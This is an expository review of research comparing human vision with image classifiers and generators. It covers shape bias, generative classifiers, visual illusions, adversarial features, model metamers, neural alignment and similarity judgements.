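Shape preference is the share of shape answers among all answers that name either the shape or the texture. Someone who names the shape in 60 images out of 100, the texture in 15 and something else in 25 has a shape preference of 60/75, or 80%. People averaged 95.9%, while the networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%. One of the networks, ResNet-50, gave an image of a cat with elephant skin a 63.9% probability of being an Indian elephant.

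Networks trained on ImageNet probably prefer texture because it is enough to label most of the photographs. A network limited to windows of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of them. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A network with the same small windows, trained and tested on these pictures, had the right label in its top five for only 10%. Training ResNet-50, which has no such window limit, on the repainted pictures raised its shape preference from 22% to 81%, so its preference for texture came from the training images rather than from a limit in its design.

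### Turning a generator into a classifier

Generators produce pictures, not labels. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, got labels from them by testing which description best helps a generator remove noise from a picture. They added noise to a test image and had the generator predict the clean version given the prompt "A bad photo of a cat". They repeated this for every other category and for different amounts of noise, and chose the label with the lowest score:

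score(label) = average of exp(−7s) × (image − prediction given that label)²

Here s is the amount of noise, from 0 to 1. The exponential gives light noise more weight, about 0.50 at s = 0.1 compared with 0.03 at s = 0.5. The score roughly measures how improbable the image is under each description. If all the labels are equally likely beforehand, choosing the label with the lowest score approximates the Bayesian calculation that some psychologists attribute to human vision.

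The researchers tested three generators on the cue-conflict images and 16 other sets of altered pictures, such as silhouettes and blurred photographs. Two of them, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models. The third, Parti, builds a picture as a sequence of codes and computes the picture's probability directly.

They also measured whether each system made mistakes on the same pictures as people:

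error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a person and a network are each right on 80% of pictures. By chance, they would both be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, which makes 68% agreement. If they actually agree on 78%, the consistency is 0.10/0.32, or 0.31.

| System | Shape preference | Accuracy on altered pictures | Error consistency with people |
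|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen (generator) | 99% | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion (generator) | 93% | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Parti (generator) | 92% | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| CLIP, one prompt per label | 80% | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| CLIP, 80 prompts per label | 57% | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B (recognition network) | 87% | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 (recognition network) | 21% | 0.56 | 0.21 |

CLIP, like OpenCLIP, learned to match images with captions. Imagen's mistakes resembled human ones more than those of any earlier system, although it wasn't trained to classify anything. They were still far less similar to people's mistakes than people's mistakes are to one another's. All three generators were also much worse than people at recognising rotated objects, and they struggled to draw an upside-down dog. The systems differ in size, training data and language component, so the table can't show which of these accounts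 for the differences in their results.

### What the noise may contribute

Noise hides fine texture sooner than large shapes, because large shapes spread over many pixels. A diffusion model therefore often trains on pictures in which an animal's skin texture has disappeared but its outline is still visible.

To test whether noise in training matters, Jaini and colleagues added diffusion-style noise to the photographs used to train a ResNet-50. Its shape preference rose from 21% to 57%, and to 78% when they also added noise to the test pictures. So noise probably explains much of the generators' preference for shape, but it can't explain all of it, since Parti reached 92% without diffusion.

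The same experiment also shows that a preference for shape does not make a network see as people do. With noise in both training and testing, the ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 0.56 to 0.43, and its error consistency with people fell from 0.21 to 0.18. Noise in a test picture also partly hides the texture, whereas people choose the shape even when the texture is in plain view, so the network's preference for shape may have a different cause from theirs.

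### Illusions in generators

Jaini and colleagues also gave generators a well-known drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. The generators redrew it as a duck facing left when prompted with "duck" and as a rabbit facing right when prompted with "rabbit", which matches how people see the two animals in the drawing. This is weak evidence of human-like seeing, because the prompt supplied the interpretation and the redrawn picture had to stay close to the original.

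Gomez-Villa, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Art of Deception*, studied illusions of brightness and colour. In one, a grey square on white looks darker to people than an identical square on black. They ran Stable Diffusion backwards from the picture and decoded the unfinished results. After a few steps, the square on white had become darker than the other in the decoded image.

The researchers repeated this test with 22,366 images in which people see one region as darker than it is. After ten backward steps, that region had darkened enough to pass the strictest of three thresholds in 84% of images. The part of Stable Diffusion that compresses pictures, used on its own, never passed that threshold. However, people see every tested region as darker than it is, so a process that darkened whole pictures might also have scored well.

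A further experiment avoids this problem by testing the generator's shifts on people. Gomez-Villa and colleagues guided another generator, DeepFloyd, to draw surroundings that would make two identical patches differ in its unfinished pictures. Fifteen observers judged the patches in 40 of these pictures and said they were different 64% of the time, compared with 13% for 40 control pictures. This is good evidence that surroundings affect colour in similar ways in the generator and in human vision. But the effect involves an early and fairly simple part of vision, and the generator's shifts occur in unfinished pictures, so they don't show that it sees anything.

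Color illusions can also fool systems that answer questions about pictures. *Evaluating Model Perception of Color Illusions in Photorealistic Scenes* (2024) reports that GPT-4o correctly judged two squares in a famous illusion from the web to be the same grey, but that a newly made picture using the same grey fooled it. GPT-4o may have memorized the famous example.

### Patterns that people cannot see

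A network can also use evidence that people cannot see. Adversarial examples are pictures with tiny changes that make a network mislabel them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the changes work because networks rely on faint patterns that do predict the label. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if the correlation survives the worst small change that someone could make to each picture.

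Each CIFAR10 photograph consists of 3,072 colour values. Suppose photographs of dogs contain a faint pattern that raises some values by 0.01 and lowers the others by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1. Nobody could see the pattern, but a network could detect it by adding up the values with plus and minus signs that match it. For dogs, the total would be higher by 0.01 × 3,072, or about 31. If each value also varied independently by about 0.2, the total would typically vary by only 0.2 × √3,072, or about 11. The pattern would therefore be a useful feature, but not a robust one, because shifting every value by 0.01 in the opposite direction would erase it.

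To test the idea on real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training picture very slightly until a classifier gave it a randomly chosen label, such as "ship" for a dog. They then built a new training set from the altered pictures and their new labels, which looked badly mislabelled to people. A new network trained only on this set correctly labelled 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test photographs, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. On a reduced version of ImageNet, it got 87.9% right, compared with 96.6% after normal training.

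In a harder version, all pictures of one kind received the same wrong label. If every dog was labeled a cat, for example, the visible evidence consistently supported the wrong answer. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR10 photographs was still 43.7%.

Critics dispute how widely this explanation applies. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the invisible features are useful in general, reasoning that if they were, networks should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples use no such features and exploit weaknesses specific to one network, a possibility Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for. Neither objection overturns the main result that networks can learn to classify photographs from evidence people overlook.

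The experiments tested classifiers, which are trained only to predict the label, so any pattern that helps predict it is useful to them. Generators may benefit less from learning such patterns. Missing the pattern in the dog example would add only 0.01², or 0.0001, to a generator's squared error per colour value.

Asperti's *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (August 2026) found that CLIP's activity differed between generated and human paintings, even though no one had trained CLIP to separate them. The difference lay along the directions in which the whole collection varied most. The separation largely remained after removing the colour and shrinking the pictures to 112 by 112 pixels. A simple classifier using CLIP's activity was no better than chance on crops covering a tenth of a picture's shorter side, but 94% accurate on crops covering 40%. The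 evidence therefore seems to lie in medium-sized structures rather than in fine detail or the overall composition.

Asperti then altered generated pictures to move them along the main direction. Changes of less than 0.05 per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, were almost invisible to people but moved four pictures by between 0.21 and 0.40 along that direction. For comparison, the four had started within 0.48 of one another.

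CLIP is not a generator, so the result mainly shows that CLIP uses evidence that people barely notice. Asperti also suggests that generators may leave faint regularities in their pictures. If so, generators have not fully learned the statistics of human paintings, even when people see nothing wrong with the pictures. However, the human paintings were photographs of physical canvases, which might explain part of the difference.

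### Pictures that only the network recognises

Networks can also be insensitive to differences that are obvious to people. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a method like the one used to make human texture metamers, but based on a network instead of a theory of the visual system. The researchers altered random noise until it produced almost the same activity as a photograph at one layer of the network. The later layers then matched too, so the network gave both pictures the same label. If the network discarded only information that people also discard, people should recognise the new picture too.

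People sorted pictures into 16 categories. Each picture had been generated to match the activations of one of ten recognition networks at a particular layer. People recognised most pictures matched at early layers, but their accuracy fell with later layers and was close to guessing (about 6%) at the last ones. Many of the pictures looked like noise. Networks trained without labels gave similar results.

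Training on repainted photographs, which had made ResNet-50 prefer shape, did not make its metamers easier for people to recognise, so a preference for shape doesn't ensure that a network keeps the information people use. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from pictures altered to fool it, made the metamers much easier to recognise, but people still couldn't reliably recognise those from late layers.

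When people failed to recognise one network's metamers, other networks usually failed too. Each network therefore seems insensitive to some differences that affect the others. This is hard to reconcile with a strong form of the hypothesis that networks are converging on one representation of the world, although that hypothesis is about ordinary pictures, not noise.

Feather and colleagues did not test image generators. A generator has to redraw the picture, so it can't discard as much as a network that outputs only a label. Its middle layers might still respond similarly to very different pictures, and the method Feather and colleagues used could test this.

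### More accurate and less like the brain

Recognition networks resemble primate vision more closely as they become more accurate, but only up to a point. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) compared networks with neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing in primates. Networks predicted the neurons' responses better as the networks' accuracy on ImageNet rose to about 70%, when the best explained about half of the variation. Beyond that, the predictions got worse. This suggests that low accuracy is not the only reason networks differ from people.

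A second set of recordings, made while monkeys looked at different parts of photographs, showed a similar reversal. EVA-02, a network from 2023 that was more accurate than people, matched the neurons no better than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019.

In the third comparison, which examined evidence directly, people playing an online game highlighted the parts of photographs they thought mattered for recognising the object. Linsley and colleagues compared these parts with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. The best match was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which captured about half the variation in people's choices. More accurate networks relied increasingly on other evidence, such as backgrounds and sometimes watermarks.

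The gap seems to come from the training task, although it resembles a difference in kind because larger networks and more data widened it. When the researchers also trained networks to use the parts that people had highlighted, the networks matched the neurons better and responded to adversarial changes more as people do. Networks of the same design can therefore close at least part of the gap.

Linsley and colleagues' result also doesn't hold for every measure. ViT-22B, a very large recognition network, relies on shape much more than ResNet-50 does and makes more human-like errors. A network's answers can therefore become more like people's even as it becomes a worse model of their neurons.

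### Judging which things are alike

People's judgements of which objects are similar also differ from those derived from networks. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, used 4.7 million judgements in which people saw three objects and picked the odd one out. They derived comparable choices from VGG-16, a recognition network, by finding which two pictures in each set of three produced the most similar activity. They then identified a short list of properties that could explain each set of choices, 68 for people and 70 for the network.

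Most of the human properties concerned meaning, such as being an animal or food. More of the network's properties were visual, such as being round or green, or a mix of visual and meaning-based. One network property that seemed to stand for "animal" was also strong for cages and wire mesh, and weak for some animals. Overall, the two sets of similarities had a correlation of 0.55. In many cases, the network and people chose the same odd one out because of different properties, which comparing their answers alone would not have shown.

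However, this difference may come from people's knowledge rather than their vision. People know that a lizard and a dog are both animals, and can use this when judging pictures. Mahner and colleagues accept that the quick, early stage of human object recognition may also rely mainly on visual properties.

In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues tried to remove the difference between models and people. They first fitted a weighted combination of one large network's activity to human similarity judgements. On new sets of three images, this matched people's choices 61.7% of the time, close to the 66.7% maximum set by disagreement among people. Since a simple reweighting was enough, most of the information needed to match those choices must already have been in the network.

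They used this fitted network to judge a huge number of ImageNet pictures, then trained other networks to reproduce its judgements. Before this training, the other networks matched the majority's choice 36% to 57% of the time on broad distinctions between very different things, where guessing would give 33%. Afterwards, they matched it 66% to 69% of the time. One network grouped lizards with plants of similar colour and texture before the training, and with other animals after it. The trained networks also tended to be less certain about the choices that took people longest.

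This shows that the right examples can easily close part of the gap. Ordinary training may never close it, since Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger system, was only about as good as the better networks were before their extra training. These studies tested recognition networks and systems that describe images, so they don't show how generators group objects.

### Competence and performance

Some differences between people and networks may result from the way researchers test them. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies cognitive science's distinction between competence and performance to this problem. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) defines competence as the internal knowledge behind an ability and performance as the behaviour that exercises it. Someone who knows a language well can still misunderstand a sentence in a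 noisy room. To compare people and networks fairly, researchers have to determine whether a difference in behaviour reflects a difference in knowledge or only an obstacle to using that knowledge.

CLIP's shape preference was 80% with one prompt per label and 57% with 80 prompts, although the network was the same, so the test partly measured how researchers extracted the answer. Geirhos and colleagues showed people each picture only briefly because the networks they tested process a picture in a single pass. People might also have answered differently with unlimited time.

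Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of comparing networks with an idealised person, which *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls anthropofabulation. For example, the best original network in Muttenthaler and colleagues' test of broad distinctions agreed with most people's choice 57% of the time, which looks poor against a perfect score but is close to the 62% rate at which people agreed with one another. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) likewise shows that researchers' human perspective can bias how they interpret a network's results.

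Firestone's distinction is a weaker defence against the metamer results, because the metamer test doesn't depend on how researchers extract an answer. It shows that a photograph and a noise-like picture produce almost the same activity at some layer. The later layers receive only that activity, so a better prompt or a fairer question couldn't recover the difference.
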